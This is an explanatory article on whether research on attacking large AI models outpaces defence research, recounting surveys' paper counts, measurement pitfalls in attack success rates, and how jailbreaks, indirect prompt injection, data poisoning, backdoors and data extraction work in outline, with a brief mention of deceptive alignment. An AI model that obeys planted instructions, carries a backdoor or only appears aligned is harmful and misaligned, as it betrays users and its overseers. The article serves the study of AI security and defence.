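# The balance between attack and defence research on large AI models

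## What attack research and defence research are

Attack research on artificial intelligence is the search for ways to make a model fail, and defence research is the search for ways to prevent, detect or limit such failures. Researchers who study large models have so far published more attacks than defences. *Safety at Scale* (2025), a survey of 574 technical papers, classes about 60% of them as attack research and 40% as defence research. The meaning of that gap depends partly on what counts as an attack or defence paper, and on how researchers decide that an attack or a defence works.

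A large model is one that developers pre-train on very large amounts of data, much of it from the public internet, and that people then use for many purposes. Language models, which power chatbots, produce text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). After pre-training, developers train them further on sample answers and human ratings, partly so that they refuse harmful requests. Diffusion models mostly make images. During training they learn to remove noise that the developer has added to pictures, so they can then turn pure noise into a new picture. Vision-language models take both images and text as input, and an attacker can use either.

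An agent is a program that gives a model, usually a language model, a task, carries out the actions the model picks, such as opening a web page or running code, and feeds each result back to the model as input for the next step. Because an agent can act, an attacker who fools it can do more than make it produce bad text, such as getting it to run the attacker's code or leak its user's files. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists delegated authority and persistent memory among agents' additions to the attack surface, which is the set of points an attacker can target.

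The field is older than large AI models. Researchers were fooling spam filters in 2004, and in 2013 two groups, led by Christian Szegedy and Battista Biggio, independently found an efficient way to construct adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that a model gets them wrong. The changes are often too small for a person to notice. For most of the following decade, the target was usually an image classifier, and the typical attacker could change each pixel by a small fixed amount, such as 8 steps on a 255-step scale. After ChatGPT came out in late 2022, attention moved to chatbots. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that this move made the field's problems harder to state. Anyone can check whether a classifier has called a cat a dog, but people can reasonably disagree about whether a paragraph is harmful.

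### The main threats

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sorts attacks by the attacker's goal. An attacker may want to make a system unavailable, make it behave wrongly, or get private information out of it. For generative models, there is a fourth goal, getting the system to help with something its owner forbids.

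Adversarial examples belong to the second group. They also work outside the laboratory. Researchers have made a road-sign classifier fail by putting black and white stickers on the signs. For text, attackers swap words or characters while trying to keep the meaning.

Poisoning happens earlier, during training. The attacker adds or alters training data, or tampers with the model's parameters directly. A backdoor is a special case in which the model behaves normally until an input contains a trigger the attacker chose. A small amount of bad data can be enough. *Recent Advances in Attack and Defense Approaches of Large Language Models* (Cui, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which poisoning 1% of the samples raised the rate of negative responses to the targeted queries from 0% to 40%.

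A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. Some jailbreaks exploit conflicts between the model's training to follow instructions and its training to refuse. Others put a request into a form that the model can understand but that its safety training never covered. People write many jailbreaks by hand, and search algorithms or other language models can also generate them. If a model's parameters are public or its developer sells a fine-tuning service, an attacker can remove the refusals more directly by training the model further.

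In prompt injection, the attacker is usually a third party who hides instructions in a web page, an email or a document, and a model that reads the material on a user's behalf follows them. Vassilev and colleagues call this *indirect* prompt injection, because they also apply the term "prompt injection" to users who override an application's instructions themselves. The attack works because a language model receives its instructions and its data through the same channel. Vassilev and colleagues compare this weakness to the flaw behind SQL injection, a decades-old way of slipping commands into a database through a field meant for data.

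The remaining threats involve confidential information. In data extraction, an attacker gets a model to reproduce pieces of its training data, which may include email addresses or phone numbers. Model extraction targets the model's design and parameters, often because knowing the parameters lets an attacker construct stronger attacks. In membership inference, an attacker tries to determine whether a particular record was in the training set. If the training set is one clinic's patient list, for instance, this can reveal that someone was a patient there.

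### The main defences

Many defences change how the model is trained. The classic method is adversarial training, in which the developer generates adversarial examples while the model is learning and adds them to the training data with their correct labels. This takes a lot of computation and usually somewhat reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs. For language models, the nearest equivalent is to collect attacks that have worked and train the model to refuse them.

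Filters check a model's inputs and outputs without changing the model itself. A filter is often a second model that classifies a request or an answer as harmful. Some defences instead alter the input, for example by paraphrasing it, in the hope that this will stop a carefully tuned attack from working. Attackers can also target the filter, and Vassilev and colleagues warn that filters may fail on the same inputs as the model they protect.

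Detection overlaps with filtering but is broader. It includes scanning training data for poisoned examples, examining a finished model for backdoors, and watching user accounts for repeated attack attempts so that the provider can ban the user or fix the weakness. Detecting an attack is not necessarily easier than resisting it. For image classifiers, Florian Tramèr has shown that detecting adversarial examples is equivalent to classifying them robustly.

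A different approach assumes that someone will fool the model and limits the resulting damage. For example, a designer can split a task between two models with different permissions, so that the one that reads untrusted web pages can't access private files. These restrictions don't make the model itself more robust, but they don't depend on it recognising an attack, which is a large part of their appeal for agents.

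Certified defences come with a mathematical proof that no attack within a stated bound can succeed. In randomised smoothing, the best-known method for images, a classifier labels many noisy copies of a picture, and the method outputs the most common label. If that label leads by a large enough margin, no change to the picture below a certain size can alter the result. Differential privacy similarly protects training data by limiting how much anyone can learn about a single record, which also limits the success of membership inference. These proofs require a precise limit on what the attacker can do, which is easy to define for changes to pixels but hard for changes to sentences.

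### What counts as a success

Whether a defence works depends on which attackers it is meant to stop, and a threat model specifies them. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) sets out the usual formulation, which covers the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For images, the capability part often takes the form $D(x, x') \leq \epsilon$, which means the attacker may replace the original picture $x$ with any picture $x'$ whose distance from it, by some measure $D$, is at most $\epsilon$. An attack that exceeds the limit may be interesting research, but it doesn't refute the defence, which wasn't designed to stop it. Without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. Research on language models almost always lets the attacker type anything.

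A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its parameters. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and look at the outputs, and grey-box attackers fall in between. Carlini and colleagues advise defenders to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, a rule that cryptographers have followed since the nineteenth century. A defence that holds up against white-box attackers also holds up against black-box ones, but the reverse isn't always true.

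The usual score is the attack success rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that it normally gives the share of *goals* an attacker achieves (say, getting answers to 100 forbidden questions), not the share of attempts that work, so it rises with the number of attempts per goal. If one attempt succeeds with probability $p$, at least one of $K$ independent attempts succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^K$. With $p$ at 1% and 392 attempts, that is 98%. The figure of 392 comes from a published comparison in which a new jailbreak method scored 89% and an older one 31%. The new method had 392 sampled responses per question to choose from, while the older one had a single response.

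Someone, or something, also has to decide whether each answer counts as a success. This judge is often another language model, and it makes mistakes. If $\alpha$ is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

$$\text{TPR} \cdot \alpha + \text{FPR} \cdot (1-\alpha),$$

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that both have a true rate of 50%. The judge is right 80% of the time on each, but it errs in different directions, and the measured rates come out at 60% and 46%. One system looks clearly safer than the other, and the whole difference is judge error. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) likewise separates the choice of how many attempts to count from the accuracy of the judge.

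Even a perfectly measured success rate describes only the attacks that someone tried. Average-case robustness is how a system does on typical inputs, and a few hundred random samples are often enough to estimate it. Worst-case robustness is how it does under the strongest attack that the threat model allows. For a classifier $f$ with loss $L$ (a number that grows as the prediction gets worse), one standard definition is

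$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x' : D(x,x') \leq \epsilon} L(f(x'), y)\right],$$

where $y$ is the correct label. This takes the worst allowed change to each input and then averages over inputs.

The two can differ greatly. Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails once in a billion cases. A million random tests would have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but a capable attacker doesn't sample at random and may find one directly. In practice, nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a large network, so researchers use the best attack they can devise, which makes measured robustness an optimistic estimate. One working attack refutes a defence, but a failed attack may only mean that the attacker didn't try hard enough. A serious test therefore uses adaptive attacks, which the tester designs against the particular defence.

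### Sorting papers into attack and defence

Counting attack and defence papers requires a rule for papers that contain both kinds of work. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, labels each paper by its dominant contribution. An attack paper mainly identifies, demonstrates, improves or evaluates a way of exploiting a weakness, and a defence paper mainly prevents, detects, mitigates or certifies against one. Zhang labels surveys, benchmarks, datasets, taxonomies and papers with no clear dominant contribution "Other" and excludes them from the analysis. The attack-to-defence ratio is the number of attack papers divided by the number of defence papers, so a split of 60% attack and 40% defence gives a ratio of 1.5.

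The rule is sensible, but it fits some important papers badly because they contribute to both attack and defence. In 2014 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published a fast method for generating adversarial examples and, in the same paper, introduced adversarial training as a remedy. Aleksander Mądry and colleagues developed adversarial training further in a 2017 paper that most people would file under defence, but that paper also contains projected gradient descent, which became one of the standard attacks. Vassilev and colleagues cite both papers for both attacks and defences.

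A method can also use an attack technique for a defensive purpose. *Safety at Scale* lists a method called UnSeg among its poisoning attacks. UnSeg is meant to protect people's data from unauthorised use. It adds imperceptible noise to images so that segmentation models, which outline the objects in a picture, can't learn from them. Zhang counts techniques for defeating facial recognition as attacks because they evade a recognition system, though a person using them to avoid being recognised would probably call them a defence.

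Benchmarks such as HarmBench and JailbreakBench provide standard requests and scoring procedures for comparing both attacks and defences, so they belong to neither side. Zhang's "Other" category covers them. The 60% and 40% in *Safety at Scale* add up to 100%, so it must have either counted papers that fit neither side as attack or defence research, or left them out.

A paper's label also depends on how closely the annotator reads it. Zhang's annotators first looked at the paper's title and its description in the survey that cited it, and they read the abstract only if the label was still unclear. A paper with both attack and defence work therefore probably tends to be labelled according to what other people cite it for. Using a single label also leaves some work uncounted, because a defence paper with a serious evaluation has to include new attacks on its own method, and these aren't added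 to the attack count.

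## Growth since 2023 and the share of attack papers by kind of model

Most research on attacking and defending large models has appeared since ChatGPT came out. A June 2025 version of *Safety at Scale* covered 390 technical papers: 20 from 2021 or earlier, 24 from 2022, 123 from 2023 and 223 from 2024. The yearly number rose about ninefold from 2022 to 2024. A later version covers 574 papers, of which 71.32% concern language models, diffusion models or agents.

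The survey team searched by keyword for papers on particular kinds of model and threat. They then removed by hand those that weren't technical or weren't about safety, and sorted the rest by type of attack or defence. Jailbreaks, adversarial examples and backdoors were the most studied attacks. Defence research focused most on jailbreaks, followed by adversarial examples.

The split was 60% attack and 40% defence in both versions, even though the mix of subjects changed a lot. The June 2025 version listed ten attacks and three defences for agents, while the later one has 99 entries on agents. If both percentages are accurate, about 110 of the 184 additional papers were attack papers, so the growth in agent research doesn't seem to have changed the overall balance much.

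### Attacks and defences by kind of model

The overall split is 60/40, but it varies widely between kinds of model. The tables in *Safety at Scale* list each method as an attack or a defence, and the numbers below come from counting their rows. These are approximate counts of papers, because a few works appear in two tables and some papers appear only in the survey's text. The prompt injection attack HouYi, for example, is listed under both language models and agents.

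| Kind of model | Attacks | Defences | Attacks per defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 95 | 48 | 2.0 |
| Diffusion models | 62 | 37 | 1.7 |
| Vision-language models | 32 | 9 | 3.6 |
| CLIP and similar models | 22 | 24 | 0.9 |
| Vision transformers | 22 | 15 | 1.5 |
| Segment Anything Model (SAM) | 11 | 2 | 5.5 |
| Agents | 65 | 34 | 1.9 |
| All | 309 | 169 | 1.8 |

CLIP and similar models learn to match pictures with captions. Vision transformers process a picture as a sequence of small patches. SAM is a widely used segmentation model.

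Attacks make up 65% of the entries in these rows, not 60%, because the table above leaves out 16 entries on aligning language models with human values and 23 on protecting intellectual property in diffusion models. Counting both groups as defences gives 309 attacks and 208 defences, almost exactly 60/40, so the survey team probably counted them that way.

It's debatable whether they should count. One of the alignment entries is the 2017 paper that introduced reinforcement learning from human feedback, which tested the method on simulated robots and video games. Three others mostly document a failure called deceptive alignment, where a model only appears to share its developer's values. Of the 23 intellectual-property entries, 13 protect people's images from being copied or edited with a model, or help to trace such use. Anti-DreamBooth, for example, adds noise to personal photos so that nobody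 can fine-tune an image generator on them. This protects a person from a model's user but doesn't make any model harder to attack.

Including the intellectual-property methods matters most for diffusion models, which have 62 attacks and 60 defences with them but 1.7 attacks per defence without them. The figure of 309 to 169 is better for the narrower question of how much work goes into protecting models from attackers.

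The ratios for individual kinds of model can also depend on small counts and on how the survey classifies defences. SAM's ratio of 5.5 is based on only two defences, so one more would lower it to 3.7. The high ratio for vision-language models is partly due to classification. Many of these models use an image encoder (the part that turns a picture into numbers) taken from CLIP, so making CLIP's encoder robust helps them too. A method called FARE does this and was tested on the vision-language models LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, but the survey counts it as a CLIP defence. Combining the two groups gives 54 attacks and 33 defences, or 1.6 attacks per defence, close to the figure for diffusion models.

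### Threats with no listed defence

Much of the gap comes from threats that have no listed defence at all. These account for 80 of the 309 attacks:

- For language models, there are 12 data extraction attacks, seven energy-latency attacks and three model extraction attacks. An energy-latency attack makes a model waste computation, for instance by getting it to write an extremely long answer.
- For diffusion models, there are 17 membership inference attacks, 14 adversarial attacks, four data extraction attacks and one model extraction attack.
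- For vision-language models, there are 12 adversarial attacks, five backdoor or poisoning attacks, two prompt injections and one energy-latency attack. All nine of the listed defences are against jailbreaks.
- For SAM, there is one backdoor attack and one poisoning attack.

Without these 80 attacks, the totals would be 229 attacks and 169 defences, or about 1.4 attacks per defence. So more than half of the gap comes from subjects where the survey found no defences, and the rest comes from subjects where it found both but more attacks.

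A defence may exist even where the tables list none. Differential privacy, for example, limits membership inference, but a search for defences of diffusion models could easily miss it because it isn't specific to any kind of model. The survey's text also mentions checking inputs at run time as an existing defence against energy-latency attacks, without listing any particular method. Still, the tables show a notable gap, with 17 methods for inferring what a diffusion model was trained on and none for preventing this.

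The survey lists nine adversarial attacks on SAM but only two defences. Several of the attacks work on a copy of the model and then transfer to other versions, and some produce a single perturbation that disrupts many images. One defence, ASAM, uses a diffusion model to create realistic adversarial images and then fine-tunes SAM on them. The other, RobustSAM, adjusts only 512 numbers derived from the model's parameters, so it takes little compute.

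### Threats with many defences

For jailbreaks, however, *Safety at Scale* lists more defences (62) than attacks (56) across language, vision-language and diffusion models. Diffusion models account for the difference, with 29 defences and 14 attacks, while attacks outnumber defences for both language models (30 to 24) and vision-language models (12 to 9).

Of those 29 defences, 24 are forms of concept erasure, which changes a trained model so that it can no longer draw a particular thing, such as nudity or an artist's style. Most of these methods train the model further. Others calculate the change to the parameters directly, or switch off the neurons most closely associated with the concept. All 29 defences were developed for or tested on Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose parameters anyone can download. A free model and a shared set of test prompts make it fairly easy to publish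 another variant, which is probably a good part of the reason there are so many.

The attacks and defences often concern different parts of the system, though. Ten of the 14 jailbreaks target external filters, and several of these were tested on commercial services such as Midjourney and DALL·E 3. Concept erasure does not strengthen these filters. Only one of the 29 defences, Ethical-Lens, screens both the prompt and the finished image. This literature therefore helps an image service that relies on filters much less than one would expect from the ratio of two defences per attack, although erasure might still help if a prompt gets past the filter.

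CLIP is the other model with at least as many defences as attacks, with 16 defences against 15 adversarial attacks and eight against seven backdoor or poisoning attacks. Full adversarial training would take a great deal of computation for a model trained on a large part of the web, but half of the 16 adversarial defences avoid most of it by leaving the model unchanged and tuning only a small set of additional inputs, known as prompts. As with Stable Diffusion, there are many defences for a model that researchers can obtain and modify with little computation.

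The ratio of attacks to defences for prompt injection is closer to the average. The language-model tables list 12 attacks and five defences, and the agent tables list nine attacks and seven defences on indirect prompt injection. Three of the attacks appear in both, making 18 distinct attacks and 12 defences, or 1.5 attacks per defence. For the other agent subjects, the ratio ranges from 1.5 attacks per defence for systems of several cooperating agents to just over three for robots.

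### Robots and other embodied agents

An embodied agent acts in the physical world, usually as a robot or a vehicle. *Safety at Scale* lists 13 attacks and four defences for embodied agents. It labels five of the attacks "red teaming" (deliberate testing for weaknesses), but some of these are closer to benchmarks than attacks. HASARD, for instance, provides test environments that focus on spatial understanding. Excluding all five leaves eight attacks and four defences.

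Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) made a much larger and more recent collection for *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, with 58 attack records and 61 defence records up to 15 August 2026. They started from two earlier surveys, checked these against several others, and added newer work. If their count is right, defence research on embodied agents has caught up with attack research, or was never as far behind as the smaller count suggested.

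But the balance depends heavily on which studies are included. Liu and colleagues divide their records into three tiers. Core studies deal directly with a large model that helps control a physical system. Adjacent studies cover related subjects, such as autonomous driving, or methods that would transfer to these systems. The third tier covers supporting infrastructure, such as robot software and networks.

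| Tier | Attack records | Defence records |
|---|---|---|
| Core | 50 | 36 |
| Adjacent | 3 | 22 |
| Infrastructure | 5 | 3 |
| All | 58 | 61 |

Attacks make up 58% of the core studies, close to the 60% in *Safety at Scale*. Attacks and defences are balanced overall because the adjacent tier has 22 defences and only three attacks. It is reasonable to include these defences, since a safety monitor designed for a self-driving car may well work on a robot that contains a language model. But attacks designed for self-driving cars may transfer too, and it seems unlikely that only three are relevant. The safest reading is that attacks still lead by about 1.4 to one among studies aimed specifically at embodied agents, and that defenders have more borrowed methods.

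Liu and colleagues also recorded where each attack enters the system and where each defence sits. They distinguish 12 possible entry points, from training data through cameras and memory to the final motor commands, and assign each attack to the first point the attacker corrupts directly. If someone puts up a sign with malicious instructions, and a robot reads it correctly but wrongly treats it as a command, the entry point is the physical environment. If the attacker instead alters the pixels the robot's camera produces, the entry point is perception. The robot may make the same dangerous movement in both cases, so sorting by outcome would have put the two attacks together.

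On this measure, attacks concentrate on perception and on the interface through which the model issues actions. Defences cluster later in the process, around checking actions and monitoring the robot while it runs. This makes some sense, because a monitor can block a dangerous movement whether the cause was a sign, a camera or a poisoned training set. But the monitor has very little time to act, and stopping one movement doesn't remove the corrupted information that led to it. If that information is in the robot's long-term memory, it can cause trouble again later.

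Few attack or defence papers cover long-term memory or networking and trust between robots. The robot's internal record of the state of the world has more defences than direct attacks. The totals of 58 and 61 don't show these differences, and a system could have as many defence papers as attack papers while some of its entry points have almost no protection. Liu and colleagues add that the number of papers on an entry point measures researchers' attention, not how likely a real attack is.

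### Duplication within attack research

Counting papers also gives a minor variant of a known attack the same weight as the discovery of a new weakness. Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) give some idea of how much this matters in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, which examines 932 papers on language-model security from the first half of 2023 to the first half of 2026. The papers came from a database that deliberately focuses on attacks and vulnerabilities, so the audit is well suited to showing what attack papers contain but can't provide an attack-to-defence ratio.

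Iyer and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to extract from the papers every attack that works through a deployed model's inputs, leaving out attacks on training. This produced 6,366 mentions from 863 papers. They then merged different names for the same attack, which left 2,521 attack groups, and sorted these into a detailed classification, again mostly with a language model. People checked a sample of 200 classifications and found 92% correct. In a separate check of the extraction step, the model had found 76 of 85 attacks, and most of those it missed were less well known.

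Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) is the most frequently mentioned attack. This 2023 algorithm searches for text to add to a request so that a model complies. It appears in 376 papers, about 40% of the collection, under 29 names. AutoDAN, another automated jailbreak method, appears in 259 papers under 11 names.

Many of these hundreds of papers must have used GCG as a baseline for comparison or to test a defence, rather than reinventing it, and some of the 29 names may just be abbreviations or different spellings. Because the naming is inconsistent, anyone who counts attacks by name will find far too many. Iyer and colleagues cut 60% of their entries by merging names and removing repeats.

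Even the 2,521 groups overstate the variety, since they fall into 401 types of attack or methods for generating attacks. Sixty of the types contain at least ten techniques each, and the largest, adversarial changes to images, contains 126. The audit also counts GCG and the text it produces as two groups, because papers refer to both. The number of distinct attacks depends on how finely one sorts them, but the number of separate problems a defender faces is probably closer to 401 than to 2,521.

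Iyer and colleagues also estimated how many of the attacks were new. The share peaked at 26.9% in the second half of 2023 and then settled at about 18%. The remaining share, more than 80%, probably overstates how much attack research is repetition. In the audit's breakdown by category, the novelty rate is the number of new attacks divided by the number of *mentions*. If the half-yearly rates use the same method, a paper that introduces one new attack and compares it with four old ones would score 20%, although such a comparison can be part of a sound experiment. Of 2,521 distinct groups, 1,133 (45%) were still classed as new after checking. That figure is an upper bound, because the checks could catch a false claim of novelty only if another paper contradicted it. The true extent of duplication is somewhere between these two readings, but it can't be determined from the audit.

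A variant of an attack can still be useful, for example if a faster or stronger version of GCG breaks a defence that withstood the original. But it doesn't create a new kind of problem for defenders, so variants raise the number of attack papers faster than the number of weaknesses that need fixing.

Correcting the attack-to-defence ratio for near-duplicates would require removing them from both sides, because defence research has variants too, such as the 24 concept-erasure methods for what is essentially one image generator. Without a similar audit of defence papers, nobody can say whether doing so would raise or lower the ratio.

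In the second half of 2023, 92% of the distinct new attacks aimed to get past a model's safety training. By the first half of 2026 that share had fallen to 74%, while the share that aimed to take over a system or its tools had risen from 5% to 16%. This fits the growth of agent research in *Safety at Scale*, although jailbreaks remain by far the largest subject.

Benchmarks cover this range poorly. Iyer and colleagues arranged the attacks in a grid of 24 cells, combining four attacker aims with six ways of getting around a system's protections. HarmBench, a standard test of jailbreaks, covers four of the cells, two of them only partly. InjecAgent and AgentDojo, which test whether agents fall for prompt injection, both cover the same two other cells. Together the three benchmarks cover at most six of the 24 cells (25%). Five cells contain no attack from the classification, including one that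 the benchmarks cover, so the benchmarks cover at most five of the 19 cells that do contain attacks.

The largest omission is service disruption, where the attacker tries to make a system slow, expensive or unavailable. The audit found 103 such attacks in 49 papers, including one that made a model produce 46 times as many tokens. None of the six benchmarks it examined tests for these attacks, so a researcher would have no standard way to show that a defence against them works. *Safety at Scale*, whose collection was built differently, also lists no defence for language models against energy-latency attacks, which have the same aim.

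## How the ratio changes with the way papers are counted

The 60/40 split in *Safety at Scale* comes from one team's classification of one collection of papers. In May 2026 Zhang tried to measure the imbalance across AI security by counting the papers that other surveys cite. The main source was 16 systematisation-of-knowledge (SoK) papers, which are surveys that organise existing research on one subject and usually come from security conferences. Labelling the works they cite and removing duplicates left 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers, or 1.24 attack papers per defence paper.

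Zhang then read a second group of surveys, on subjects from speech recognition to deepfakes, and recorded how many attack and defence papers each cited on its topic. The text gives the number of surveys as 21, but the table lists 24, of which 21 have a figure for attacks. Fifteen surveys have a calculated ratio, with a mean of 2.15.

A ratio of 1.24 means that 55% of the papers are about attacks, and 2.15 means 68%. Most of the 16 SoK papers cite more attacks than defences (12 by the table, 11 by the text), so attacks would lead even without one or two odd cases, though the size of the lead depends on them.

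### Recalculating from the same tables

| Calculation | Attacks | Defences | Attacks per defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 SoK papers, duplicates removed | 644 | 518 | 1.24 |
| 16 SoK papers, duplicates kept | 787 | 563 | 1.40 |
| Same, without the survey of black-box attacks | 615 | 558 | 1.10 |
| Same, without the survey of certified robustness | 768 | 401 | 1.92 |
| Same, without either | 596 | 396 | 1.51 |
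| 15 further surveys, counts added together | 627 | 374 | 1.68 |
| 15 further surveys, average of the ratios | | | 2.15 |

Suya and colleagues' survey of black-box attacks supplies 172 of the 787 attack citations, and Li and colleagues' survey of certified robustness supplies 162 of the 563 defence citations. If Zhang had missed Suya's survey, the attack and defence counts would be almost equal, and if Zhang had missed Li's, the ratio would be nearly two to one. If the 1,162 unique papers were a random sample of the field, the 95% margin of error on the ratio would run only from about 1.11 to 1.40. The choice of surveys therefore affects the ratio much more than the number of papers does.

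Removing duplicates cut the attack citations by 18% and the defence citations by 8%, so the surveys share more of their attack citations than their defence citations. Some of this difference probably arose by chance from the choice of surveys. Two of the 16 cover the same subject, the reconstruction of private data from the updates that devices send when they train a model together, and both cite more attacks than defences.

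The second group of surveys has a different problem, which is how to average them. Suppose survey $i$ cites $a_i$ attacks and $d_i$ defences, so its ratio is $r_i = a_i/d_i$. Adding up all the papers first gives

$$\frac{\sum a_i}{\sum d_i} = \frac{\sum d_i r_i}{\sum d_i},$$

which is also an average of the ratios, but one that weights each survey by its number of defence papers. The simple average weights all surveys equally. Three of the 15 cite only six to eight defence papers each and have ratios above 3. They make up 37% of the sum of the ratios but cite just 6% of the defence papers, so they raise the simple average much more than the pooled figure.

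Averaging attack-to-defence ratios also gives extra weight to surveys that cite more attacks. A survey with 50 attacks and 10 defences has a ratio of 5, and one with 10 attacks and 50 defences has a ratio of 0.2. Their average is 2.6, although together they cite equal numbers of each. Inverting the 15 ratios before averaging gives 0.76 defences per attack, or 1.31 attacks per defence, whereas averaging them directly gives 2.15. Averaging the ratios of the 16 SoK papers in the same way would give 4.3, half of it from the black-box survey.

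1.68 is the better figure for the number of attack papers per defence paper. The median, which is 1.8 for both groups, is also reasonable because no single survey affects it much, but it describes the typical survey rather than the field.

The average leaves out Nguyen and colleagues' survey of machine unlearning (removing the influence of particular data from a trained model), which is in the table with 14 attacks and 68 defences but no ratio. Including it would lower the pooled figure to 1.45 and the mean to 2.03. There is a case for leaving it out, because people often use unlearning for purposes other than defence.

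### How a survey's subject affects its ratio

The two surveys that affect the ratio most cover opposite halves of the literature on whether someone can fool a model with altered inputs. The survey of black-box attacks has 34 attack papers per defence paper, while the survey of certified robustness has more than eight defence papers per attack paper. Surveys of membership inference differ in the same way, but by less. A 2022 survey of attacks by Hu, Salcic and colleagues has 64 attack papers and 35 defence papers. A 2023 survey of defences by Hu, Yan and colleagues has 17 attack papers and 54 defence papers.

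Zhang notices that the five most attack-heavy SoK papers each deal with one class of attack, and the defence-heavy ones mostly deal with a defensive method. An SoK paper on differential privacy cites no attack papers. A total across such surveys therefore depends on which subjects survey authors picked, and their choices may not reflect the proportions of attack and defence research.

Subject doesn't explain everything, though. Four of the further surveys are about language models, mainly jailbreaks:

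| Survey | Attacks | Defences | Attacks per defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowlton and colleagues, 2026 | 25 | 31 | 0.81 |
| Yi and colleagues, 2024 | 53 | 30 | 1.77 |
| Dong and colleagues, 2025 | 37 | 17 | 2.18 |
| Hakim and colleagues, 2026 | 41 | 8 | 5.13 |

An SoK paper on jailbreak guardrails, by Wang and colleagues, has a ratio of 0.60, lower than all four surveys, as one would expect from its subject. But the ratios of the surveys at the top and bottom of the table differ by a factor of six, even though both appeared in the same year and have titles that say they cover attacks and defences. The most likely reason is that the two teams defined the subject differently, perhaps by including or excluding general safety training and content filters. The four surveys combined have a ratio of 1.81, close to the median for all surveys, but someone who read only one of them could conclude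 that defences lead or that attacks lead five to one.

Only two of the 16 SoK papers are specifically about language models, the one on guardrails and one on membership inference. The ratio of 1.24 therefore mostly reflects research on earlier kinds of AI system, and it is weaker evidence about large models than readers might assume from its date.

### Differences between conferences

Security conferences and journals account for 189 attack papers and 90 defence papers in Zhang's SoK collection, a ratio of 2.10. For AI venues the figures are 332 and 297, or 1.12. The individual conferences vary more:

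| Field | Conference | Attacks per defence |
|---|---|---|
| Security | USENIX Security | 3.50 |
| Security | IEEE S&P | 3.00 |
| Security | NDSS | 2.33 |
| Security | ACM CCS | 1.95 |
| Machine learning and general AI | ICLR | 0.95 |
| Machine learning and general AI | ICML | 0.84 |
| Machine learning and general AI | NeurIPS | 0.82 |
| Machine learning and general AI | AAAI | 0.71 |
| Computer vision | CVPR | 4.64 |
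| Computer vision | ICCV | 10.00 |
| Computer vision | ECCV | 17.00 |

The last two figures are probably based on only one or two defence papers each. If the venue counts use the list without duplicates, attack papers outnumber defence papers by 126, and security venues account for 99 of that difference although they published 24% of the papers. Preprints and all remaining venues would then have slightly more defence papers than attack papers, 131 to 123.

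Other counts support the general pattern. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) reports that, of the 2023 papers on evasion (the use of adversarial examples) at IEEE S&P and USENIX Security, 21 were about attacks and four were about defences. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) covers more than 400 papers from six leading conferences over three years. About 74% of the papers at machine-learning conferences dealt with defence, compared with 40% at vision conferences.

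The fields are in the same order as in Zhang's count, but the ratios are very different. A ratio of 4.64 at CVPR means that only 18% of the papers were defences, less than half the share that the 2021 survey found at vision conferences. The two large SoK papers are a plausible cause. According to the 2021 survey, black-box attacks were gaining popularity at vision conferences, and certified defences stood out at machine-learning ones. Adding a long list of each would make vision conferences look more attack-heavy, and machine-learning conferences more defence-heavy, than they are.

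The count therefore depends heavily on which venues are searched. *Landseer* (2026), a review of machine-learning defences, collected 54 works. Twenty-eight came from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, and only seven from the four security conferences in the table. A search limited to security conferences would have missed most of these defences.

### Changes over time

In the SoK collection, attack and defence papers were few and roughly equal in number until about 2015. Attack papers began to outnumber defence papers around 2016, and the gap widened from 2017 and was largest in 2021. It then appears to narrow, but Zhang warns against reading this as a real change. Surveys take time to write and publish, so they cite few papers from the last year or two, and both counts fall after 2022 even though the field was growing quickly.

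It isn't clear which way this citation lag shifts the ratio. If researchers usually find a defence some time after an attack, a survey that stops early will miss more defences than attacks and make the imbalance look too large. But the yearly figures from Liu and colleagues for robots and other embodied agents show the opposite effect. They list 28 attack records and 38 defence records up to the end of 2025, then 30 and 23 from January to mid-August 2026. A survey that stopped in December 2025 would have reported a clear lead for defence, but by mid-August the totals were almost equal, at 58 attack records and 61 defence records. The effect of lag probably depends on whether a subject has just had a burst of new attacks or is developing defences in response to one.

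### Other biases and their direction

Keyword searches probably raise the ratio of attack to defence papers in most counts. Attack papers tend to name the threat, such as "jailbreak" or "backdoor", while defences against the same threat may appear under robustness, privacy, alignment or access control. A search for threat names will therefore find attacks more reliably than defences, though a search for "robustness" or "alignment" would do the reverse.

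Such choices can have a large effect. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, for a study of how AI safety and ethics research treats racial harm. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), by Roytburg and Miller, had covered many of the same conferences, using keywords to filter papers and a language model to sort them. Of 1,882 matched papers that Roytburg and Miller called safety research, Silva's method classified 27% as safety, 31% as reliability and 32% as general machine learning. Most of the disagreement comes from definitions, because the earlier study counted robustness and uncertainty as safety. Two teams can therefore disagree about how to classify most of the papers before they label any as attack or defence.

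The ratio in Silva's data also depends on what counts as a defence. Among 2,182 safety papers, 422 were mainly about red-teaming, 124 about safeguards, 127 about adversarial robustness and 398 about alignment training. If red-teaming counts as attack research and only safeguards count as defence, there are 3.4 attack papers per defence paper. Adding adversarial robustness to the defences lowers the ratio to 1.7, and adding alignment training as well lowers it to 0.65, which reverses the imbalance. The categories weren't designed for this comparison, and some of the robustness papers probably contain attacks.

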